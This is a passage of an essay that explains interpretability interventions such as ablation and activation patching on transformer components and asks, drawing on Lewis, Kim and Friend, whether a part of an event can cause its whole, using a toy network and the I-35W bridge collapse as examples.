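# Causal interventions on parts of neural networks, and whether a part can cause its whole

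## What it means to intervene on part of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the calculations inside it. Its main experimental method is intervention, in which a researcher switches off or overwrites part of the network while it is running and looks at what happens to the output. Suppose a language model normally completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but stops doing so when one part is switched off. Researchers usually conclude that this part is causally responsible for the correct answer.

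If removing a component changes what a network does, that doesn't obviously show that the component causes the behaviour, because it may only be part of it. Things depend on their parts as well as on their causes, and removing something to see what changes may not distinguish the two. For example, a performance of a symphony would have gone differently without its slow movement, but hardly anyone would say that the slow movement caused the performance it was part of.

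Interpretability researchers have their own, mostly different, reservations about what interventions show. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of overwriting the activity at one layer and finding that a chatbot refuses more requests. Intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it doesn't follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component actually does), since several accounts of a component's role can predict the same effect. Both papers assume that a successful intervention has found some causal relation, and the philosophical question is whether it has.

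### The parts of a transformer

A neural network consists of many small calculations, each feeding into others. A typical one takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output is called an activation, and it varies with the network's input, while the weights stay the same.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

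The peculiar thing about the design is how the layers pass on their results. A layer doesn't replace the vectors it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as a channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

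$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are whatever the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The attention term is itself a sum. The usual presentation stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this comes to the same thing as giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up what comes out. So every head puts its own term into the total. The terms aren't independent of one another, though: layer 40 computes its term from a total that already includes what the first 39 layers added.

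After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A standard formula then converts these scores into probabilities. For "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris".

Researchers intervene on units of very different sizes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, including single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons). "Component" is a convenient word for any of these, or for individual weights, which are another possible target. None of them is obviously the right unit. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true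 decomposition. They think the best way to divide it depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

A circuit is a subset of components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given task. The best-known example completes repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, a two-layer network can predict C with two kinds of head. One kind, in the first layer, copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. The other, in the second layer, uses that information to find what followed B last time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a *minimal* subgraph responsible for a task. This is stricter than common practice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically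 don't claim to have found the smallest set that works. Circuits also usually account for only part of the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80% of the variance.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input.

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Choose a component and a replacement value, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs (the choice can matter a good deal).
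3. Run the network again on the same input. When the computation reaches the chosen component, insert the replacement value and let everything later proceed from there.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat over many inputs to get an average effect.

Ablation is a blunt method because an activation can matter to the answer in several ways. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations a model computes for "The Colosseum is in" contain many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Wiping out an activation will hurt the answer if the activation matters to *any* of these. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes this limitation to small groups of neurons each encoding parts of several concepts, so that disabling one group disturbs much more than the function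 under study. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but don't determine how.

### Patching

Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for example "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
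2. Choose which activations to patch, for example the output of one MLP.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
6. Repeat for the other components of interest.

If the patch moves the answer towards "Paris", the component has something to do with the identity of the landmark. It needn't have anything to do with English or geography, because both prompts share those. Changing the second prompt isolates different information. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model represents the language. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but one asks for its city and the other for its country, patching finds what determines which fact the model retrieves.

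The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is the other one. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour, while *denoising* puts clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda read noising as testing whether the activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether they are sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose a later component gives the right result only when two earlier heads both have their clean values. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one head has no effect, so denoising them one at a time finds neither.

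Ordinarily a patch affects everything computed after it. A refinement, path patching, lets the changed value reach only one chosen later component, which helps to tell a direct influence from one that passes through something in between. (The literature on causal abstraction, which supplies a formal theory of all this, calls a patch an interchange intervention.)

### A network small enough to compute by hand

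Real networks are too large to follow number by number, so a small example helps. Its input is a number x, and its two components are A = 2x and B = x. The output is their sum, Y = A + B, and the network's answer is "yes" when Y is at least 2 and "no" otherwise. Here are four runs with x = 1.

| Intervention | A | B | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Ablate A to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
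| Ablate B to zero | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Patch in A from x = 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | yes |

Mueller and colleagues describe a standard way of scoring such results, the indirect effect, which is some measure of the output on the normal run minus the same measure on the run with the intervention. With Y as the measure, ablating A has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 and ablating B has an effect of 3 − 2 = 1. If the measure is the answer instead, ablating B has no effect. Many reports that a component does or doesn't matter involve a similar choice of measure.

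The patched run gives 7 because A has its value from x = 3, which is 6, while B still has its value from x = 1. An unpatched run on x = 3 gives 9. The patch therefore moves Y from 3 to 7, which is four of the six steps to 9. Barez and colleagues describe a measure of how much of the difference between two runs a patch recovers, and A scores two thirds on it.

Ablation and patching can also give different results for the same component. Ablating B leaves the answer at "yes", but patching in B's value from x = −2 makes Y equal 2 − 2 = 0, which is a "no". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows the same effect beyond this toy example, using constructed pairs of inputs for which several components carry the deciding information. Patching any one of these components flips the decision, while ablating any one of them doesn't. Ablation only removes a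 component's contribution, whereas a patch can supply a contribution that pushes the other way.

In the toy example, A and B don't interact before the sum, so changing one doesn't change the other. In a transformer, however, changing an early component generally changes the activations of later ones too.

### What "the whole" refers to

Whether a part can cause its whole depends on which whole is in question, and with networks there are at least three candidates.

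In one sense, the network is an object made up of weights and their connections, which persist between runs. The component that computes A is part of the network in this sense, as a valve is part of an engine.

The complete run is an event that begins when x = 1 goes in, ends when "yes" comes out, and includes everything computed on the way, such as A's having the value 2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* distinguishes patching activations, which alters a single realised computation, from editing weights, which alters what generates every computation. Overwriting A with zero during one run gives Y = 1 in that run. Changing the 2 in A = 2x to a 0 also gives Y = 1 when x = 1, but it produces a different network, which outputs "no" for every x below 2, whereas the original output "yes" for every x from two thirds upwards.

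Last, there is the output at the end of the run, such as Y's having the value 3, the answer "yes" or, in a language model, the logits. When interpretability researchers write that a head causes a behaviour, they usually mean that it causes such an output, or a pattern in such outputs over many prompts. Williams and colleagues note that what a mechanism explains may be an event, a behaviour or a condition, so readers can't always tell which from a paper's wording alone.

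A is part of the run, but it is less clear whether A is part of the output. One could argue that it is, because Y is a sum and A supplied 2 of the 3. One could also argue that Y is a single number computed after A, and that the network would have produced the same number with A = 1 and B = 2. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in the residual stream, because a transformer computes its logits from a vector that is a sum including a term from every head.

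Interpretability's account of causation doesn't remove the difficulty. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, on which one event depends on another if the first would have occurred had the second occurred, and would not have occurred otherwise. By this definition, on the run with x = 1, the answer "yes" depends on A having the value 2 rather than zero. But the complete run also depends on A having that value, if it couldn't have been the same run with a different value of A.

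There are four main views of such cases. Most of the philosophers cited here were not writing about neural networks, so applying their views to A and Y extends what they wrote. Lewis and the philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim held that a whole can depend on a part without being its effect, and that a part therefore doesn't cause its whole. Defenders of part-whole causation hold that some causes are parts of their effects. On the constitution view, a component's activity helps make up the behaviour and does not cause it. This relation is called constitutive relevance, and Craver, Glennan and Povich explain it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* as being part of the mechanism responsible for a phenomenon. Interventionists hold that a causal claim needs only well-defined variables and a well-defined way of setting one of them, so if setting A to a new value changes Y,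 A is a cause of Y.

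## Kim and Lewis on why a part does not cause its whole

### Causation as a chain of dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, tried to say what makes one particular event a cause of another. He meant ordinary events such as battles, strolls and deaths, and he left aside general causal claims and the question of which of an event's causes counts as *the* cause. His account uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. On his view, "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true when some possible world that lacks both c and e is more like the actual world than any world that lacks c but contains e.

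Let $O(c)$ be the proposition that c occurs, and read $A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B$ as "if A were true, B would be true". Then e depends causally on c, where c and e are distinct events, if

$$O(c) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; O(e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg O(c) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg O(e)$$

If c and e both occurred, the left-hand condition holds automatically, so the only remaining question is whether e would have occurred without c.

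Causation doesn't always require dependence, because an effect may have a backup cause. Suppose that c produced d, which produced e, and that something else would have produced e if c had been absent. Then c caused e, although e doesn't depend on c. Lewis therefore counts c as a cause of e when a chain of events leads from c to e, each depending on the one before. Here d depends on c, and e depends on d, because without d, c would still have stopped the backup.

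Lewis also had to keep his analysis from counting effects as causes of their own causes. A working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but he argues that the pressure doesn't depend on the reading, because if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong and the pressure the same. The smallest change that removes an event usually leaves history unchanged until just before that event, then allows a small violation of the laws of nature. An ablation similarly leaves everything earlier in the run unchanged, but one component's value no longer follows from the calculation that normally determines it. Overwriting Y in the small network leaves A at 2, so A doesn't depend on Y.

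For parts and wholes, the key word in this analysis is "distinct", which Lewis hardly explained in 1973. He did notice that some dependence isn't causal. For example, the laws of planetary motion depend on the law of gravitation, but nobody would say that the law of gravitation causes them. Laws aren't events, though, and he hoped that dependence between events would always be causal.

### Kim's four cases

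In the three-page note *Causes and Counterfactuals*, Kim (1973) replied that counterfactual dependence is much broader than causation, even between events. He gave four kinds of example.

1. Some dependence is logical. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday. In case days of the week don't count as events, Kim adds the example of George, who turned 21 in 1971 and couldn't have done so without a birth in 1950.
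2. One event may be part of another. If Kim had not written "r" twice in succession, he would not have written "Larry".
3. People do one thing by doing another. If Kim had not turned the knob, he would not have opened the window. Turning the knob caused the window to be open, but it didn't cause his *opening* it.
4. One event may settle that another occurs without causing it. If his sister had not given birth when she did, Kim would not have become an uncle at that moment.

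The "Larry" case bears most directly on networks, but Kim doesn't argue for his verdict on it. He says only that he sees no causal relation between writing "rr" and writing "Larry". Most readers probably agree with him. But at the end of the same note he lists what people use causal judgements for, including explanation, prediction, control and assigning responsibility, and asks how well a theory of causation accounts for these uses. Control seems to count against his verdict. Anyone who can stop Kim writing the "rr" can stop him writing "Larry", just as anyone who can ablate the right head can stop a model answering "Rome". If writing "Larry" isn't an effect of writing "rr", then being able to control one thing by way of another isn't enough for causation.

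### What makes two events distinct

Lewis (1986), in *Events*, accepted the verdict on "Larry" and used it to work out what "distinct" has to mean. He identified an event with the class of regions of space and time in which it occurs, taken from different possible worlds, with at most one region from each world. On this account, the conditions for an event's occurrence make up its essence, and anything else true of it is accidental. Nero's fiddling was essentially a fiddling, but only accidentally a fiddling while Rome burned, because the same fiddling could have happened without the fire.

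Four definitions follow, the last of them from the postscripts that Lewis added to his 1973 paper.

- Event e *implies* event f if, necessarily, whenever e occurs in a region, f occurs in that region too.
- Event e is *essentially part* of event f if, necessarily, whenever f occurs in a region, e occurs in some region included in it.
- Event e is *part* of event f, where both actually occur, if some actual event that implies e is essentially part of some actual event that implies f.
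- Two events are *distinct* if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and they have no part in common.

The definition of "part" looks roundabout because most wholes could have had slightly different parts. Sebastian takes a stroll and could have taken one step fewer, so his last step isn't essential to the stroll. But it is essential to a more detailed event, a stroll with exactly those steps. Because the detailed event implies the stroll, the step is part of the stroll.

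Implication can hold between events that occupy exactly the same region. In Lewis's example, John says "Hello" rather too loudly. Lewis thinks two events occur: the greeting, which would have occurred even if John had spoken softly, and the loud greeting, which would not. He needs both because they have different causes and effects. John's tense state caused the loud greeting but not the greeting. The greeting caused Fred to say hello back, but the loud greeting didn't, because Fred would have answered a quiet hello too.

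Without the greeting there could have been no loud greeting. If the two were distinct, the 1973 analysis would make the greeting a cause of the loud greeting, which Lewis regards as plainly false. He therefore says that they are different events but not distinct ones, just as he and his nose are different things but not distinct ones. His general rule is that if two events are not distinct, neither can causally depend on the other, whatever counterfactuals hold between them.

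The rule applies directly to Kim's "Larry" example, which Lewis extends. Someone who writes "Larry" also writes "Larr" and "rry", which overlap in "rr". No two of these four events are distinct, so writing "rry" can't depend causally on writing the whole of "Larr". It may well depend on writing "La", because that was finished before the "rry" began.

Kim's other cases need different treatment. Lewis denies that there are events whose essence mostly concerns other times and places. His example is the widowing of Xanthippe, which would have to occur wherever Xanthippe was when her husband Socrates died. If it were a genuine event, the cooling of Socrates's body would depend on it, so the widowing would have caused the cooling. Requiring causes to be distinct from their effects doesn't rule this out, because the widowing and the cooling are clearly distinct. Lewis concludes that Socrates's death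 made Xanthippe a widow, but that no further event occurred where she was. He would presumably say the same about Kim's becoming an uncle and George's reaching 21. Lewis's remarks in the postscripts about raising a flag suggest that "opening the window" is ambiguous. It may refer to the turning of the knob, described by its effect, or to the whole affair, of which the turning is a part, and neither is distinct from the turning.

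A sceptic might object that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. Lewis says that he dare not count the two greetings as distinct because his theory would then give the wrong answer, but that is no reason for someone who doubts that the answer is wrong. The philosopher Toby Friend, who argues that some parts do cause their wholes, thinks that the rule excludes too much. Still, the definitions make the verdict precise, so anyone who shares Kim's intuition about "Larry" can apply it to cases where intuition gives no clear answer, such as neural networks.

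### Fragile events

How much an event could have differed and still been the same event often determines whether one event depends on another. In the postscripts, Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner. A fragile event has a rich essence, meaning it would have had to meet many conditions to occur at all.

Suppose a patient would have died at 4:08, but a doctor keeps him alive until 4:12. If a death at a different time would have been a different death, then the 4:12 death would not have occurred without the doctor, who therefore caused it. Lewis takes this to be absurd. It is no better to count every death the patient might have died as the same death, because then the only way to cause it would be to deprive him of immortality.

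If an effect is fragile, even things that barely affected it count as its causes. In Lewis's example, a man called Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the time of death, so if the death is fragile enough, the dinner is one of its causes. Likewise, when a gentle soldier in a firing squad doesn't shoot, his not shooting is a cause of the death, since one more bullet would have changed the death slightly.

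Very rich essences would also rule out causation that clearly exists. An event with such an essence could not have occurred unless everything in its region had gone exactly as it did. It would imply every other event in that region, so none of those events would be distinct from each other and none could causally depend on another. But an electron's acceleration does causally depend on its presence in a field, and both occur in the same region. Lewis concludes that no genuine event has an essence that rich.

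The philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a different kind of rich essence, on which an event could not have had causes other than its actual ones. Lewis objects that this would make it trivially true that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. On an analogous view of the small network, this particular "yes", which came partly from B, could not have come from A alone. Every component that contributed to an answer would then pass the test for causing it, even if ablating that component left the answer unchanged.

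Lewis doesn't think that ordinary events have a definite degree of fragility. In his view, saying that the organisers should have postponed a performance until the singer recovered amounts to the same thing as saying that they should have cancelled it and put on another one later. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which of several events, some more fragile than others, "the performance" refers to.

One of his illustrations happens to be a network. Two neurons, C₁ and C₂, both stimulate a third neuron, E. Either would have been enough to make E fire, but E fires more vigorously when both do (Lewis admits that this is probably fictitious). If the vigorous firing is a different event from the feeble one that would otherwise have occurred, then it depends on C₁ and also on C₂, and they are joint causes. If it is the same event in a different manner, it depends on neither of them taken singly. The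 run with x = 1 has a similar structure. Ablating B lowers Y from 3 to 2 and leaves the answer at "yes". Y's having exactly the value 3 is a fragile event that depends on B, while the answer "yes" is a sturdier one that doesn't. So choosing a measure for an ablation's effect is partly a choice about how fragile an event to explain. (Lewis himself later moved to a theory of influence, which considers how changes in a cause would alter the timing and manner of its effect.)

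A similar question applies to the event the researcher removes. Lewis insists that to suppose an event absent is to suppose it gone entirely, not replaced by a barely different one, so without the vigorous firing, E would not have fired at all. Setting A to zero seems closer to this than nudging it from 2 to 1.99, after which the answer would still be "yes". But the match isn't perfect, because zero is just another value A could have had on some input, whereas a neuron that doesn't fire has done nothing.

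### Piecemeal causation and loops

People often say that one long process caused another that overlaps it, or even that a process kept itself going. Lewis gives the example of a public address system turned up so high that it howls with feedback. The howl as a whole doesn't cause itself, since it isn't distinct from itself, but each part after the first has an earlier part as its cause. Lewis calls this piecemeal causation, and he accepts saying that the howl causes itself if people mean only this. He treats historical claims the same way. It is hard to know what would have happened without an entire economic depression, but easier to say that a particular bankruptcy would not have occurred without some particular earlier event. One may still say that the depression caused the bankruptcy, even if the bankruptcy was part of the depression.

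In this last case, the whole causes a part. It is less clear whether piecemeal causation ever lets a part cause its whole. In the postscripts, Lewis requires every part of the effect to depend on some part of the cause, directly or through a chain. A part can't meet that condition if the whole also contains things that happened earlier or independently. He is more lenient in *Events*, where he remarks that people loosely say c caused e when one or more parts of c caused one or more parts of e. By that standard, an early battle in a war caused the war because it caused some of the later fighting.

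Lewis's strict theory also has a gap, because it requires distinctness for each step of causal dependence but not for the two ends of a chain. An event can therefore cause itself by causing a distinct event that causes it, and it can cause an event it overlaps in the same way. Lewis left this possibility open to accommodate time travel. But he rules out events that cause something without causing anything distinct from themselves. For this reason, the entire history of the world, taken as one event, has no causes or effects, even though all causes and effects are among its parts.

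The gap seems to extend beyond time travel, although Lewis doesn't say so. A part can apparently cause its whole if the causal chain leaves the whole and comes back in. Suppose that a war's opening battle frightens a foreign banker into making a loan, and that the loan pays for a second campaign. If the war could not have been the same war without its second campaign, it depends on the loan. The loan isn't part of the war, so this dependence is causal. The loan in turn depends on the opening battle, so by Lewis's definitions the battle caused the war it was part of. One could reply that without the second campaign it would have been the same war, only shorter, but that reply won't work for every example.

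A single run of a network contains no such route, because everything computed between the input and the output is part of the run. A conversation with a chatbot might contain one. Suppose the model's first reply prompts the user to ask another question, and all the model's runs during the conversation count as one long event, which doesn't include the user's typing. A component that shaped the first reply could then be a cause of the long event, even though the component's own activity is part of that event.

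### Kim's theory of events

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* summarises Kim's theory of events. An event is an object's having a property at a time, which he writes as $[x, P, t]$. The event exists if and only if x has P at t, and $[x, P, t]$ is the same event as $[y, Q, t']$ if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′. This divides events very finely. For example, Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his killing Caesar are two events, because stabbing and killing are different properties.

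Lewis criticises the idea that the object, property and time are all essential to an event, which would make events fragile in the way he objects to. Kim didn't hold quite that view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that a stroll could have happened a little earlier or later, and he was sympathetic to the idea that a leisurely stroll needn't have been leisurely. But he did think the object was essential, so if someone else had gone out instead of Sebastian, that would have been a different stroll. Lewis disagrees, and thinks that when one member of a firing squad fires the only live round, another member might have done that same shooting.

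Kim's conditions make it easy to tell whether events are identical, but they don't settle whether events are distinct in Lewis's sense. By Kim's identity condition, writing "rr" and writing "Larry" are two events, and so are a stroll and a leisurely stroll. Kim says the two strolls are different but not entirely distinct, since one includes the other, and he compares them to a table and its top. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a table top is smaller than the table, whereas the stroll and the leisurely stroll take up the same space and time. Lewis's notion of implication avoids this problem because it doesn't require one event to be smaller than the other.

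### A's place in the run

In the run with x = 1, A was 2, B was 1, Y was 3 and the answer was "yes". For Kim, A's having the value 2 at one moment and the network's carrying out the whole calculation would be two events, because they have different objects, properties and times. By Lewis's definitions, the smaller event is part of the larger. If it is an essential part, a run with another value of A would have been a different run. This run then depends on A's having the value 2, as writing "Larry" depends on writing "rr", but the dependence isn't causal because the events aren't distinct. If it is an accidental part, the same run still occurs when A is ablated, though it goes differently, so the run doesn't depend on A's having that value. In both cases, the run doesn't causally depend on A's activity.

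Ablating A to zero changes Y from 3 to 1 and the answer from "yes" to "no". If these later events share no part with A's activity, then A's activity is one of their causes, just as writing "La" may be a cause of writing "rry". But it doesn't cause B to have the value 1, because B is computed directly from x. So A doesn't cause the run even piecemeal by the stricter standard, which requires every part of the run, including B and the input, to depend on A. It does by the looser standard in *Events*, which requires only that A cause some part of the run.

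Researchers' causal claims about heads are usually about outputs rather than complete runs, so most of them are compatible with Lewis's rule, unless the output contains the head's contribution as a part. The rule is a problem for claims that treat the behaviour to be explained as the whole process by which the network reaches its answer, because the head's activity is part of that process.

### Whether a whole can act on its parts

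Kim later took up the reverse question, whether a whole can affect its parts. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim 1999) discusses emergentists, who think that complex systems have properties with causal powers beyond those of their parts. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, for example, held that conscious states direct the nerve impulses from which they arise, as a rolling wheel carries its own atoms along. Kim's worry is about a whole that affects the same parts on which it depends. He accepts that large things can affect small ones. A falling vase that weighs a kilogram pushes air molecules aside, for instance, and none of the vase's parts weighs a kilogram.

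Suppose that a whole W has property M at time t because its parts have certain properties and stand in a certain relation at t. One part, $a_j$, contributes by having property $P_j$. Kim thinks that W's having M at t can't cause $a_j$ to have $P_j$ at that same time, because an object can exercise the powers that come with a property only if it already has the property. If $a_j$ is still acquiring $P_j$ at t, it can't yet help to give W the property M, so W doesn't have M at t and can't affect $a_j$ by having M.

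The difficulty disappears when time passes between cause and effect. When a bird flies from one point to another, its state at the start, including its tail's position, is a cause of where its tail is a moment later. Kim finds nothing mysterious in this. Similarly, in a transformer, the residual stream lets the state of the network so far affect what one of its parts does next. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, defends emergence by supposing that a thing's parts have latent powers as well as manifest ones, and he too sees no problem with downward causation that takes time.

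Kim still thought that emergent properties faced a problem, even when time passes between cause and effect. His reason was the exclusion argument, outlined below.

1. Suppose that a higher-level property M causes another higher-level property, M\*, to appear later.
2. M\* depends on a lower-level property P\*, which is enough to bring it about. So M can cause M\* only by causing P\*.
3. M itself depends on a lower-level property P, which is enough for M and also enough for P\*.
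4. P can therefore do all the causal work, and M has nothing left to do unless it is identical with P.

Placing M in a causal chain between P and P\* can't preserve M's causal role because, as Kim says, the relation between P and M isn't causal. He had made much the same judgement about "rr" and "Larry" a quarter-century earlier.

Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, disputes step 2 of a version from Kim's 2005 book. Kim illustrated that step with a lump of bronze. Its surface structure now is enough to make it yellow now, so its colour a moment ago seems not to matter. Campbell replies that explaining the colour by the present surface structure and explaining it by the earlier colour don't obviously compete. Under Kim's exclusion principle, an event can't have two sufficient *causes* at one time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination, but Campbell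 argues that the surface structure determines the colour in some way other than by causing it.

A different objection concerns how far the argument extends. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that psychological properties depend on neurological ones, which depend on chemical ones, and so on down to particles. If each level takes the causal work away from the level above, then only the lowest does any. Physics hasn't established that there is a lowest level, and if there isn't one, nothing causes anything. Block imagines a lawyer who argues that a tobacco company owes no damages, since it is an open question in physics whether matter has a bottom level and therefore an open question whether cancer ever kills. The lawyer must be wrong, so Block rejects the principle that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at another. (James Woodward, the best-known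 interventionist, also resists Kim's conclusion, but on the basis of his own account of causation.)

Kim anticipated this worry, and Block quotes his answer from an earlier book. Kim says there that a person's mental, neural and chemical properties all belong to the same person, so no causal power passes from the person to his cells. Block replies that it still passes from some of the person's properties to others, which is also a problem. Kim's better answer is that some properties of a whole are identical to its having certain parts in a certain arrangement, as being water is identical to being H₂O. A property can't compete with itself, so no causal power drains away. Block objects that the same property can arise from quite different arrangements. Diamond and glass are both rigid, and rigidity plays the same role in the laws of motion for both, although only diamond is a crystal. Kim usually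 divides such a property into several, one for each arrangement, but Block says Kim hasn't justified this.

The components of a network look like a hard case for Kim's answer. A network can run on many kinds of chip, so A's having the value 2 corresponds to different electrical states on different machines and doesn't seem to be identical to any one type of electrical state. If the exclusion argument works, the electrical states cause the answer, and neurons and attention heads cause nothing. That conclusion is much broader than the one about "Larry", which denied only that a part causes its whole.

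Lewis's account of distinctness suggests how to keep the modest conclusion without accepting the sweeping one. He considers the objection that counting both the greeting and the loud greeting counts something twice. He replies that this is no more double counting than listing both molecules and their atoms among the things that exist, because the members of each pair aren't distinct. If A's having the value 2 and the electrical state that underlies it also aren't distinct, they needn't compete as two independent causes would. Both could then cause the answer, though neither would cause the other.

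## Friend's case that some parts do cause their wholes

Lewis's rule is that no event depends causally on one of its own parts. Friend argues in *Can parts cause their wholes?* (2019) that nobody has properly justified this rule. To defend part–whole causation, he describes a case in which a part looks very much like a cause of its whole, then tries to show that the usual reasons for denying such causation aren't good enough. Like Lewis, he considers only events.

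### The collapse of Bridge 9340

Bridge 9340 carried the I-35W highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. It collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to some of the bridge's gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of a truss. According to the NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the plates at the joints labelled U10 were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch. The bridge's weight alone was enough to push parts of them beyond their yield stress, the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 had made the bridge heavier, and on the day it collapsed it was also carrying traffic and construction materials.

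The NTSB worked out the sequence from the wreckage, a computer model and a surveillance video. The top of a diagonal beam slipped sideways at one U10 joint, and the plates around it gave way. The load shifted to the matching joint on the other side of the bridge, and that joint failed the same way. The south end of the centre span began to drop, similar plates tore at the north end, and the span fell into the river. A truss of this design can't carry its load by another route if a main member fails, so the whole truss was likely to collapse once the U10 plates had failed.

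Friend thinks the plates' failure was clearly part of the collapse. The plates were part of the bridge, and a full description of the collapse would have to mention what happened to them. To show that the failure was also a cause, he appeals to three marks of causation: explanation, responsibility and control. All three are on Kim's list of what people use causal judgements for.

On a popular view, explaining an event means saying what would have made a difference to it. The NTSB's chairman said that with correctly designed plates, the bridge would not have collapsed under that day's loads. Strictly speaking, this remark is about the plates' design, not their failure. Friend replies that a mistake made in the 1960s could explain the collapse only through the plates' failure in 2007.

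The NTSB blamed the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, for not ensuring that its staff did the necessary calculations, and criticised the state and federal officials who reviewed the design. Friend thinks it makes sense to blame whoever designed and approved the plates if the plates' failure caused the collapse. The failure was also a point of control, since making the plates fail earlier would have brought the bridge down earlier, and changing how they failed would have changed how it fell.

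Much of this evidence is about the design, which wasn't part of the collapse. One can agree that the design error caused the collapse without agreeing that the plates' failure did, because the error may have caused the first stage, which then caused the later ones. Friend doesn't deny that such readings are possible, but he asks why anyone should prefer them to the simple one, and he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who do.

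### Causes inside their effects

One standard objection is that a part lies within the time and place of its whole, whereas a cause should come before its effect, or at least be somewhere else. Friend grants that a part of an event begins no earlier and ends no later than the whole, but denies that this prevents it from being a cause.

Philosophers have long had examples of causes that seem to be simultaneous with their effects. Kant's was a lead ball that makes a dent in a cushion for as long as it rests there. Physics casts some doubt on such examples, because no influence can cross a distance $d$ in less than $d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. But this limit is no obstacle when the distance is zero. Friend therefore borrows an example from Huemer and Kovitz, the Lorentz force on an electrically charged particle:

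$$\vec{F} = q\vec{E} + q\vec{v} \times \vec{B}$$

Here $q$ is the particle's charge, $\vec{v}$ its velocity, and $\vec{E}$ and $\vec{B}$ the electric and magnetic fields at its present location. The force at a given moment depends on the fields at that moment and location, so the cause and the effect coincide in time and place.

Friend argues that this equation describes causation, even though equations have no direction, because experimenters can change the force by changing the fields or the charge but can't usually do the reverse. He also suggests that the example counts against Kim's principle that an object must have a property before it can exercise the powers that come with it.

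The field isn't part of the force, so the example doesn't show that any part causes its whole. It only removes one reason for thinking that none could, and Lewis didn't rely on that reason. His case against part–whole causation depends on distinctness, not location. In *Events*, he imagines goblins, made of matter that passes through ours, fighting a battle in the same place and at the same time as a philosophy conference. He thinks the battle and the conference would be distinct events and that one might even cause the other.

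### Identity, implication and parthood

Lewis required a cause and its effect to be distinct in several ways, and Friend considers these separately. The least demanding requirement is that they not be identical. The plates' failure meets this requirement because it ended sooner than the collapse and took up less space. Some philosophers hold that a whole is its parts, which might make each part partly identical to the whole. A part that caused its whole would then partly cause itself. Friend replies that nobody has shown partial self-causation to be as objectionable as full self-causation.

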